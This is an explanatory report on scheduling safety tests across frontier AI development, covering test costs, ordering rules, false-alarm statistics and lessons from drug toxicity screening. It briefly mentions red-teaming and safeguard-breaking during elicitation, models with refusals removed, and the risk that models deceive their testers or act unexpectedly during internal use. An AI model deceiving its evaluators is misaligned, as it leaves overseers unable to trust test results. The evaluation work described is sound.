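# When to run safety tests in the development of frontier AI models

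## Safety tests and the stages of building a frontier model

A frontier AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Developers build these models in stages over months, running safety tests along the way to find out whether the model has dangerous abilities, will help someone do harm, or produces abusive text. Some of these tests are slow and expensive, but others are cheap enough to run at almost any point, so developers have to decide when to run them.

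A *safety screen* is a cheap, mostly automated test, useful for sorting models into those that need closer study and those that do not. An *in-depth evaluation* is a slow and costly test, such as weeks of probing by experts or a trial with human participants.

### From training data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and later updates. In practice, these stages overlap. The resources needed to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

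At the data stage there is no model yet, so developers can test only the data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) screened a training set for text on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents, and a small classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) examined the rest. The screening took a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did. Models trained on the filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, but they could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt.

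A developer can still change anything at the data stage, but nobody knows for certain what a change in the data will do until a model has trained on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists expensive experiments and slow feedback among the obstacles to this kind of work. By the data stage, a developer has also spent more money than it might seem. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only around 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Total computing bills have since grown a great deal. Anthropic's came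 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Pretraining comes next. The developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and other material, and the model learns to predict what follows. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the result is a *base model*. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints* or snapshots. The first checkpoints are the earliest versions of the real model that anyone can test.

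While pretraining is under way, the developer can stop the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or change the remaining data, but starting over is harder. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of training a 30-billion-parameter model in three months, reports that a project usually has enough compute for only one full-length pretraining run, which takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, but can run tens or hundreds of trials of post-training, the other main stage. The team first made two pilot runs, stopping them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), to find problems before the main run of 11.8 trillion.

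Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), and reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). They can now test something that resembles the eventual product, but by this stage they have usually spent most of the run's money. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which gives an unusually full breakdown for an open model with 32 billion parameters, reports about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 chips, for a total of $2.75 million at rental prices. On those figures, pretraining cost roughly $2.3 million.

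Olmo 3 is a small project by frontier standards, and the split may well differ in larger ones. In the experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of computing for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28% as the models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. It is unclear whether that trend continues up to frontier size.

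Mistakes are easiest to repair in post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between training and tests until the model meets their specification. Ettinger and colleagues did this on a small scale. They trained four versions side by side for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours merging them, testing them and choosing a checkpoint. A quick safety screen would add little time to a pause that the developer takes anyway.

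*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. By then, engineers have often given the model tools and web access and put filters around it, so testers can examine the whole system. The developer has spent nearly all of the development money but can still tighten access, add safeguards or send the model back for more post-training. Outsiders know very little about what happens at this stage.

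Release narrows the options further. A company can still alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot recall the copies. In both cases, development continues after release, and so does the need for tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists changes after release that call for a retest, including a major update, a new tool such as web search, or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. It also lists outside inventions that let people get more out of an unchanged model.

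*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested its models after pretraining, after instruction training, and again after some extra training on maths problems. It included the third test because earlier studies had found that even harmless training of this sort can erode safe behaviour.

### Three cheap screens

A *capability screen* measures what a model can do. Most use questions with a fixed answer, which a computer can mark. A harmless item might be "Which enzyme copies RNA into DNA? (A) ligase (B) reverse transcriptase (C) amylase (D) helicase." Real screens use harder questions, closer to the work a weapons maker would need to do. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Each has four options, so a model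 that guesses will score about 25%.

A *misuse screen* measures how often a model helps with harmful requests. The tester sends requests that the model should refuse, such as "Write a text message that tricks my aunt into telling me her bank password", and a second program checks whether each reply gives real help. HarmBench is a widely used collection of such requests.

A *toxicity screen* measures how often a model produces insults, threats or slurs. The tester might have the model complete the sentence "People who support the other team are" twenty times, then use a classifier to count the abusive completions.

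The capability screen measures the limit of what a model can do, while the other two measure how it tends to behave. One success shows that a model can solve a problem, but a failure may come from a lack of ability, a badly worded question, or a refusal. Testers therefore work on *elicitation*, which means bringing out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute used better prompts, different settings, extra training, attempts to break the safeguards, and *scaffolding*, which is software around the model that gives it tools and lets it try repeatedly. A tester who elicits and tests on the same tasks will overrate the model, so the institute used separate tasks for each.

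Refusals are a particular problem in capability tests because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that cannot answer. Many developers therefore test a *helpful-only model*, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests, also called a "low-refusal model" in industry documents. These developers reason that a determined attacker could remove or bypass the refusals anyway.

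Testers need to run misuse and toxicity tests on the version that people will use, with its refusal training in place. A helpful-only model would fail a misuse test by design, so testers would learn nothing from the result.

Refusals come largely from post-training, so a misuse score taken before it describes a model that few people will use. Knowledge is more durable, and O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. An early screen might therefore catch what a model knows about viruses but miss the planning and tool-use skills it acquires later.

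### Screens, in-depth evaluations and what sets them off

The AI Security Institute described its testing practice, as of about 2024, in three tiers. The lightest was automated and took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. The middle tier added hand-made elicitation and some expert testing, and took one to two weeks. The heaviest took several weeks and involved full *red-teaming*, in which specialists act as attackers. It sometimes also included a *human uplift study*, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

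The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading developers, gives similar times. Automated comparisons with older models take days. When a model may be close to a level of concern, testing it for specific dangerous skills takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Full attack simulations need so many resources that running one for every model may be impractical.

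Most of the difference in cost comes from the people each test needs. Once someone has written the questions and marking rules, an automated screen needs little more than computer time, and it can cover many subjects. Red-teaming needs the time of scarce specialists and usually covers each scenario once. A human study needs participants, a control group and careful analysis.

Light tests give uncertain results. The AI Security Institute warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and it treated as an open question how often a light test misses something that a heavier one would find. Developers can err on the side of caution by sending more models for closer study than need it, and the Frontier Model Forum says some do. How cautious to be depends on how much each test costs and how often it is wrong.

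A *trigger point* is an event, fixed in advance, that requires a safety test, such as reaching a set amount of computing, a jump in scores on general benchmarks, or the start of a new stage. A *gate* is a point that a project may not pass until someone has reviewed the test results. In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that clinicians and developers agree on pass marks for each gate in a product's development, based on the risk of the particular use.

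A trigger point obliges a developer to run a test, and a gate obliges the developer to wait for the result before continuing. If there is a trigger point but no gate, the test can start on time and staff can still have been using the model for a month before the result arrives.

### Why an unfinished model can fail a test

A base model continues text. Given the enzyme question above, it may produce a fifth option or another quiz question, because quiz pages tend to continue that way. It may therefore score zero on the question even if it has learned the right answer.

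This kind of failure is easy to misread in a capability screen, because the developer hopes for a low score on dangerous biology. Misuse screens have a similar problem. A base model that rambles in response to a harmful request has neither refused nor helped, but a careless marking scheme could count the response as safe.

One way round this is to test the model without asking it for an answer. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, has a separate format for models without instruction training. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the prompt, adjusts for the answer's length, and marks the item correct if the right answer scores highest. In the enzyme example, "reverse transcriptase" would have to score higher than "amylase" after the words "The enzyme that copies RNA into DNA is". *When Should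 We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* made a comparable change for safety by giving its base models harmful requests as text to complete.

Another difficulty, Ettinger and colleagues note, is that models with little training often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. For early decisions, they used a smoother measure: the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure can fall steadily before the ordinary score starts to rise.

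Developers can also give the checkpoint a little instruction training before they test it. *No Second Run* did this routinely and found that in some cases where the base model's scores seemed to have stalled, light fine-tuning revealed gains. This takes more work than running a benchmark, but far less than full post-training. It makes a low score more believable, but it cannot reveal a skill the model has yet to learn.

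### Saving effort and preventing harm

Developers need to consider both when a safety test would save the most effort and when it must happen to prevent harm, which may be different times.

Early tests save effort in a different way in drug development, where companies also test a long series of candidates and most of them fail. A drug company usually drops a toxic candidate, because it cannot train the toxicity out of a molecule, and a modified molecule is a new candidate that must be tested again. An early failure therefore saves the company everything it would have spent on that candidate from then on. An AI developer usually retrains a failing model, so finding the failure early saves only the work that it would otherwise have to repeat.

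The amount of work to redo depends on which stage of training caused the fault. If Ettinger and colleagues had found a fault that came from post-training, they would have had to redo at most nine days of work. If only different pretraining data could fix the fault, they might have had to redo all 56 days. Early screens should save the most work on pretraining faults, provided that these can be detected in an unfinished model.

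When to test for a harm depends on how the harm would come about. The Frontier Model Forum argues that misuse by people with few resources becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so developers can address it close to release. It makes exceptions for models that might act on their own in unexpected ways, models that might deceive their testers, and models that a capable adversary would want to steal. Such models can cause harm during internal use or even during training, so a test in the last week before release would come too late.

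## Theory: how cost and accuracy set the order of tests

Factories faced a simpler version of this problem in the 1950s. Inspectors had several tests to run on each item, any of which could lead them to reject it, and needed the order with the lowest average cost. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, traces the solution to two papers in the *Journal of Industrial Engineering*. H. Walter Price set out the problem in 1959 and proposed comparing every possible order, which means comparing more than 3.6 million orders for ten tests. In 1960 L. G. Mitten proved that inspectors could find the best order by dividing each test's cost by the chance that an item fails it, then running the tests from the lowest ratio to the highest.

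Other researchers reached the same rule independently. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) alongside Mitten. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) cites a 1972 paper by Butterworth.

### The ordering rule

Suppose there are two tests, and work on a candidate stops as soon as it fails one. Test 1 costs c₁, and a candidate passes it with probability p₁. Test 2 costs c₂, and a candidate passes it with probability p₂. The developer always pays for whichever test comes first, but pays for the other only if the candidate passes. The average cost is therefore:

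- c₁ + p₁c₂ with test 1 first
- c₂ + p₂c₁ with test 2 first

Test 1 should go first if c₁ + p₁c₂ is the smaller of the two. Rearranging that condition gives c₁(1 − p₂) < c₂(1 − p₁), and dividing both sides by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) gives

c₁ / (1 − p₁) < c₂ / (1 − p₂).

Since 1 − p is the chance of failing, this is Mitten's rule. Each ratio is the average amount the developer spends on a test per failure found.

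The same comparison works for a longer list. Swapping two neighbouring tests doesn't change the cost of the tests before them. It doesn't change the cost of the tests after them either, because a candidate reaches those only by passing both of the swapped tests. A swap therefore lowers the total cost whenever a test with a higher ratio comes just before one with a lower ratio, and repeating such swaps puts the ratios in rising order.

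In an invented example, a safety screen costs $5,000 and 10% of models fail it, while an in-depth study costs $500,000 and 25% fail it. With the screen first, the average cost is $5,000 + 0.9 × $500,000 = $455,000. With the study first, it is $500,000 + 0.75 × $5,000 = $503,750. Ranking the tests by cost per failure found also puts the screen first, at $50,000 compared with $2 million for the study.

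Low cost alone does not justify running a test first. If only 0.1% of models fail the screen, its ratio rises to $5 million and it should run second. Running it first would cost $504,500 on average, compared with $503,750 for running the study first. The study should go first whenever fewer than 0.25% of models fail the screen.

The classical results rely on exact failure probabilities, as *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) points out, but AI developers rarely have them. A screen that 10% of models fail would still pass 20 models in a row about 12% of the time, so a short run of passes is weak evidence that the failure rate is low. Wrongly putting the screen second costs $48,750 per model if 10% of models fail it, while wrongly putting it first costs at most $1,250, even if no model fails it. A developer who is unsure of the failure rate should therefore run the cheap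 screen first.

Many safety screens work the other way round, with a good result ending testing and a bad one leading to closer study. When a single pass is enough, Ünlüyurt's rule is to divide each test's cost by its chance of passing. If the $5,000 screen clears 90% of models and only the rest go on to the $500,000 study, the average cost per model falls to $55,000. The saving is much larger, but so is the danger, because no later test will catch an unsafe model that the screen has cleared. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes using both kinds of test, with a growing set of automated evaluations for frequent use and "deep dives" by experts.

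### What one early test is worth

Mitten's rule assumes that tests are error-free and counts only the cost of testing. An early safety screen sometimes gives wrong results, and most of the money it could save is training cost, which the rule leaves out. Ünlüyurt describes a 2013 study in which Gabbert and Weikard used both error rates and costs to choose chemical toxicity tests.

A simple version for a single test needs three quantities. *Prevalence* is the share of models that are unsafe. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe models that the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe models that it passes. The expected gain from the test is then

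prevalence × sensitivity × spending avoided
− (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm
− price of the test.

In another invented case, 5% of models are unsafe, and the screen has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The developer still has $50 million to spend on the model, a false alarm costs $2 million in delay and investigation, and the screen costs $50,000. On average, the screen saves $1.5 million that would have been spent on unsafe models. Subtracting $190,000 for false alarms and $50,000 for the screen leaves an average gain of $1.26 million.

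Even so, most of its alarms are false. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be unsafe, and the screen would flag 30 of them along with 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24%, would be real. An alarm from this screen therefore justifies a closer look at the model, but it is a poor reason to abandon it.

These figures also somewhat overstate the screen's value. A developer who skipped the screen and sent every model for the $2 million investigation would still gain $600,000 if the investigation found every unsafe model. The screen adds only the remaining $660,000.

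If the developer runs the same screen when the dangerous capability has barely begun to emerge, and sensitivity drops to 5%, the expected saving shrinks to $125,000. The costs stay the same, so the test loses $115,000. An immature model might set off fewer false alarms, but if that rate fell from 10% to 5%, the test would still lose $20,000. At the original 10% false alarm rate, the screen needs a sensitivity of at least 9.6% to break even.

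Testing earlier can save more money but is more likely to miss the problem, so the best time for a test is a compromise. The table illustrates this with invented figures for spending and sensitivity, keeping everything else as before.

| Time of the test | Still to spend | Sensitivity | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | $80 million | 20% | $560,000 |
| Later checkpoint | $50 million | 60% | $1,260,000 |
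| Just before release | $5 million | 90% | −$15,000 |

The most accurate test in the table costs more than it saves because there is so little money left to save. It could still be essential for preventing harm, which this formula leaves out.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Even if one early test is worthwhile, repeating it at every checkpoint raises the chance of a false alarm. With 90% specificity, a safe model has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one false alarm across ten independent tests. Keeping that chance at 10% would require a specificity of about 99% for each test.

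Tests on successive checkpoints of one model are unlikely to be independent, since each checkpoint will often fail the same questions as the one before. This lowers the overall chance of a false positive but does not remove the problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school experiment in which the treatment had no effect, and checked the accumulating results 100 times as more pupils joined. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate gave a false positive in 37.6% of the simulations. A hundred independent tests would have given at least one false positive more than 99% of the time. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) simulated repeated comparisons between equally good systems and found a false-positive rate of 16.38%, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single check.

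To limit false positives from repeated checks, a developer can schedule the checks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each, or use a statistical procedure that stays valid regardless of the number of checks. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, the procedures of the second kind kept false positives to about 2%. These methods usually have somewhat less power to detect a real effect.

Repetition is more dangerous when a developer keeps testing until the model passes. A screen with 60% sensitivity passes an unsafe model 40% of the time, so that model has a 92% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a related problem with AI systems that receive many updates. Even if every new version gets its own 95% or 99.5% check, the risk builds up because each version is another chance for a bad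 one to pass. The paper proposes setting one limit on the risk over the system's whole life and dividing it among the updates.

### Accuracy against speed

The inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratories became able to make and screen far more molecules. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) argued that a fall in *predictive validity* could explain much of this increase. Predictive validity is how well an early test result forecasts the outcome that matters later, which they measured as the correlation between the two.

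In their model, every candidate drug has a score on an early test and a true quality that only later trials reveal. The company keeps the candidates that score above a threshold. A faster test lets the company screen more candidates and so set a higher threshold, keeping the best one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. The survivors will be unusually good drugs if the test predicts quality well, but if it doesn't, they will mostly be molecules that happen to score well.

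Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 in the correlation, which many researchers would regard as too small to notice, mattered more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates screened. Combining several weaker tests did not make up for their lower correlations. In one simulation, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened, compared with one in 33 for two tests at 0.7 and one in 70 for three at 0.6. The single test also produced fewer false discoveries.

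Scannell and Bosley's model is theoretical and does not prove that lower validity caused the rise in drug costs. They call that claim a hypothesis, and they concede that estimates of a test's predictive validity are educated guesses at best. Their results apply to searches in which good candidates are rare and the company keeps only a few. They say the numbers would differ where most candidates are good.

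A frontier developer usually cannot screen 10,000 finished models and keep the best, since it may have only one full pretraining run, as in *No Second Run*. The drug-screening model fits better for small trial runs, data mixtures and post-training variants, where a developer may compare hundreds of candidates.

Still, accuracy matters more than price even for a single model. In the example with $50 million left to spend, making the screen free would gain $50,000. Raising its sensitivity by ten percentage points would gain $250,000, and raising its specificity from 90% to 95% would gain $95,000.

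AI tests are already becoming much cheaper. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) chose each question according to the model's previous answers, and found that about ten questions could stand in for several full safety benchmarks, cutting their cost by 97–99%. This makes frequent tests easier to afford. But the short test estimates the score on the full benchmark, so it will be a poor forecast of real harm if the full benchmark is.

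Scannell and Bosley recommend stating a test's "domain of validity", a term from physics for the conditions under which a theory or model holds. For example, a misuse screen's record on finished assistants would be no evidence of its accuracy on base models.

### Tests that overlap

Mitten's rule also requires the tests to be independent, and AI tests often are not. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten well-known capability benchmarks. Safety tests overlap too. Across eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors accounted for 77% of the variation: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Results on HarmBench and a similar benchmark, SORRY-Bench, had a correlation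 of 0.89.

A benchmark's description is a poor guide to which other benchmarks it will overlap with. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently, and benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a subject. BBQ, a common test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Its questions describe ambiguous situations where the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model can get them wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

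Overlap changes the order of tests because each test should be judged by how many additional failures it will find. Suppose a developer has two similar $5,000 screens, each of which 10% of models fail. If only 0.2% of the models that pass the first screen fail the second, the second costs $2.5 million per failure found, which is more than the $2 million for the in-depth study. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. But five tests have only 120 possible orders, so a developer with good enough data could compare them all, as Price originally suggested.

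A second test is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Alarms from the earlier screen were real 24% of the time. If the developer acts only when another screen of equal accuracy also raises an alarm, and the two screens' errors are independent, 65% of the joint alarms will be real, but the pair will catch only 36% of unsafe models. If the second screen repeats the first's errors exactly, only 24% of the joint alarms will be real. Scannell and Bosley found that an extra test could even make decisions worse if it agreed closely with the existing test but had little connection with the final outcome.

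### When a developer can repair a model

An AI developer usually retrains a model that fails a test, whereas the factory inspector threw away an item that failed. In *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, the operations researchers Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar allowed a limited number of repairs. Their ordering rule uses the chance that testing ends for good at a given test, instead of the chance of failing it. Grieshop describes a similar rule, by John Miller, for army recruits who could retake a course they had failed. Under both rules, a test tends to go later if most of those who fail it will eventually pass.

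Retraining an AI model to fix one fault can introduce another, whereas a recruit who retakes a map-reading course does not forget how to march. A cautious developer will therefore repeat the tests that the model passed before retraining.

Suppose that every repair works and that the developer then reruns all the tests done so far. With the original $5,000 screen and $500,000 study, testing costs $631,750 on average if the screen goes first and $680,500 if the study does. The difference is $48,750, the same as when a failure ended the project. Mitten's rule still gives the right order in this simple case, but now because a failure in a later test means repeating the earlier ones. If the developer reran only the failed test, the order would not affect the cost.

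Whether the developer can repair the model has a larger effect on the value of an early test. The $50 million saving in the earlier example assumes that the developer drops an unsafe model altogether. If repeating $5 million of post-training could fix the fault, the early test would save only that $5 million and, with everything else unchanged, would lose $90,000 on average. The test breaks even when it avoids $8 million of work, and a pretraining fault is more likely to require that much.

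### Harm before the test

The calculations so far include money spent on tests and training but leave out any damage an unsafe model does while the developer waits to test it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, discusses the risks of developing and testing more capable models internally and describes work on stronger safeguards at every stage of training.

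One way to include such harm is to add a term to the formula: prevalence × sensitivity × the expected harm between this test and the next. If an unsafe model would cause an average of $10 million of harm in that time, the screen with 60% sensitivity is worth another $300,000.

The threat of harm can also justify running tests side by side. Agnetis and colleagues proved that a deadline is the only reason to do this when the aim is to minimise expected cost. Running the $5,000 screen and the $500,000 study together costs $505,000, which is $50,000 more on average than running the screen first and stopping if the model fails. The extra cost may be worth it if staff are waiting to use the model or already using it.

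Harm during development also changes what an early test has to do. A test meant to protect people during internal use only needs to detect what the current checkpoint can do, whereas a test meant to save money must predict how the finished model will behave, and it will fail if the dangerous capability has yet to emerge. A low score on a well-elicited test could be enough to decide whether staff may use this week's checkpoint, even if it is almost no help in predicting the behavior of the model released months later.

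## Industry records: earlier toxicity testing and the failure of drugs

In the 1990s, drug companies began moving safety tests to earlier stages of development, a practice known as *front-loading*. They have also recorded which drug candidates failed, when, and why, so their records offer some evidence of what earlier testing achieves.

### Where candidates fail

A new drug begins in *discovery*, where chemists look for molecules that act on a *target*, usually a protein involved in a disease, and modify the best ones. The company then chooses a candidate and tests its safety in animals in the *preclinical* stage. Trials in people follow. Phase I checks safety in a small group, Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug works in patients, and Phase III is a large trial to confirm the result. The company then applies to a regulator for approval. *Building a Tiered Approach to In Vitro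 Predictive Toxicity Screening* (McKim, 2010) reported that the whole process takes about 12 years and costs more than a billion dollars, and cited an estimate that one in 10,000 chemicals reaches the market.

*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives success rates from a 2014 industry factbook for each step after discovery. The table's last column applies them to 100 candidates.

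| Step | Success rate | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First toxicity study to first dose in a person | 66% | 66 |
| First dose in a person to first dose in a patient | 44% | 29 |
| First dose in a patient to first confirmatory trial | 26% | 7.6 |
| Confirmatory trial to application | 72% | 5.4 |
| Application to launch | 91% | 4.9 |

About a third of drug candidates drop out before anyone takes them. The success rate is lowest later, when the company tests whether the drug works in patients. By then the company has already spent a lot of money. Tsaioun, Bottlaender and Mabondzo (2009), in *ADDME*, cited an estimate of up to $100 million to bring a compound to Phase I. Santoro (2026), in a commentary on AI in drug development, put the average cost of a single trial at about $4 million in Phase I, $13 million in Phase II, and $20 million or often far more in Phase III.

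Newer figures are much the same. For 2014 to 2023, Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) put the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I at 6.7%, compared with the 7.5% implied by the older rates in the table. The data covered 10,954 programmes, each for one drug and one disease, and only 28% of those in Phase II advanced further.

It is less clear whether drugs' odds of success are getting worse. *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, from Citeline's parent company Norstella, reports a lower success rate in each successive analysis. *The endless frontier?* found that failures had become less common among projects that entered a phase by 2013, though they were still more common than in the 1990s. The data company IQVIA (2026) reports that success rates across the industry are steady.

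Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, criticised earlier estimates for covering short periods and for biases in how they followed drugs from one phase to the next. Both the table and Citeline's 6.7% depend on multiplying the rates for separate steps.

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected published drug failure rates from 1963 onwards. NAMs, or new approach methodologies, are alternatives to animal tests, and several of the authors belong to organisations that promote or develop them. On average, about 90% of drugs that entered human trials failed in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. These averages are rough because many of the datasets overlap, but they don't suggest that six decades of better tests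 have made failure in trials less common.

### Why they fail

In 2015, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer published a joint analysis of their failed drug candidates. According to *MitoToxy assay* (Contreras-Baeza, Ceballo and colleagues, 2019), 356 compounds failed before human trials between 2000 and 2010, and the companies stopped 211 of them (59%) over safety.

*Why do so many promising compounds never become drugs?* (Magee, 2019) uses the same analysis to break down all the failures between 2006 and 2010, including those in human trials. Magee wrote it for Understanding Animal Research, a group that defends animal experiments. Toxicity in animal, cell or computer tests accounted for 40% of the failures. Companies dropped another 32% of the compounds because they had decided to leave that area of medicine. Harm in human trials accounted for 8%, other commercial reasons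 for 7%, and a lack of benefit to patients for only 4%. Earlier toxicity testing could not have prevented the 39% of failures that were business decisions.

Drugs fail for different reasons in later trials. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* reports on 174 failures between Phase II and application, from 2013 to 2015, for which companies gave a reason. The drug did not work well enough in 52% of them and was not safe enough in 24%. Shih (2018) cites similar studies in which poor efficacy accounted for about 50–60% of failures in Phases II and III. The four companies' figure of 4% is so much lower because they counted every failed candidate, and many never reached a trial large enough to show whether they worked.

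Earlier toxicity tests can therefore address the main cause of drug failures that occur before human trials, but only about a quarter of the expensive failures late in development. Some of the late failures attributed to poor efficacy may also have begun as safety problems, because doctors can be forced to keep the dose of a toxic drug too low to work.

### Moving the tests earlier

Since the 1950s, regulators have relied on animal studies to predict how a new drug will behave in the human body. Because these studies are slow and expensive, companies used to leave them until only a few compounds remained. In the 1990s, automation and miniaturised equipment let laboratories test large numbers of compounds on cells and enzymes instead.

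The first big success was in *pharmacokinetics*, which is how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes a drug. Pharmacokinetic problems caused about 40% of failures in human trials in the early 1990s. After companies began testing for them during drug discovery, the share fell to 11% according to Tsaioun and colleagues, and to less than 10% by 2000 according to McKim.

A computer can run some of these checks before anyone has made the molecule. The chemist Christopher Lipinski's "Rule of 5", for example, predicts whether the body will absorb a drug taken by mouth, using the molecule's weight, how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water, and the number of places where it can form hydrogen bonds. The rule has exceptions, including some natural compounds that became successful drugs.

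Companies then tried to test for toxicity earlier, too. A typical sequence began with computer programs that flag suspicious chemical structures, continued with tests on cells, and ended with short animal studies. To choose its tests, Bristol-Myers Squibb studied about 100 compounds that had failed during development over 12 years. According to Drug Discovery Trends' *Tracking Drug Safety from the Ground Up*, the company concluded that a combination of methods would work best.

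Toxicity was harder to predict than absorption. A drug has to cross a few known barriers to be absorbed, such as the gut wall, and a layer of cells in a dish can imitate that wall quite well. But toxicity can arise in any organ. It is sometimes caused by a substance that the body makes from the drug, and sometimes appears only after repeated doses.

McKim judged that ordinary cell tests had not reliably predicted toxicity in animals. Laboratories often measured a single sign of cell death, at one or two concentrations that had little to do with the amount in an animal's blood. *Reducing attrition in drug development* (Roberts, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2014), a study by AstraZeneca's toxicologists, also found that computer and cell methods did not consistently predict the toxic effects of repeated doses well.

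Early safety tests of AI models have a similar limit. A quiz can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology fairly directly, but the ability to carry out a long cyberattack may develop later in training, just as some toxicities take two weeks to appear, so an early test could miss it.

### Earlier failures or fewer failures

In 2008, toxicologists argued that the aim of their work was to move failures to an earlier stage, not to reduce their number, as was commonly said. Companies would spend more at the start but would stop spending money on molecules that were going to fail anyway. They still considered animal studies the best guide to human risk, but wanted versions that used little of the compound, gave quick results, and suited the drug's planned use.

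By that standard, front-loading can succeed even if the same share of molecules fails in the end. The fall in pharmacokinetic failures is a possible example. Suppose that 90 of every 100 drugs entering human trials failed both before and after the new tests were introduced. If pharmacokinetics caused 40% of those failures before and 10% after, pharmacokinetic failures would fall from 36 to 9, while failures from other causes would rise from 54 to 81. This could happen if many candidates had more than one serious flaw, since a drug that the body absorbs well can still fail to treat the disease.

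Researchers still disagree about how to read these figures. In 2026 Groenen, a critic of *Need for NAMs*, argued that better pharmacokinetic tests had redistributed failures without reducing them. Filipova, Fox and colleagues replied in *Six decades of evidence* (2026) that the original analysis had raised this only as a possibility. Groenen also suggested that failure rates stay high because companies stop weak projects quickly, regulators demand more, and the remaining diseases are harder to treat. If so, front-loading could be saving a lot of money without changing the overall failure rate.

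Santoro describes a more recent comparison, a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules designed with the help of AI and tested in human trials. Their success rate in Phase I was 80–90%, compared with about half for ordinary drugs. In Phase II it was only about 40%, which the analysis treated as normal for the industry. IQVIA found a Phase I success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies over the latest three years.

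Santoro's explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules but is little better than before at choosing the right target. Even so, the consulting group estimated that a drug's chance of reaching the market had roughly doubled, from 5–10% to 9–18%. These drugs did about as well as others in Phase II, so the failures had not simply moved there. But the sample is small, and the estimate assumes that Phase III success rates will stay at their historical level.

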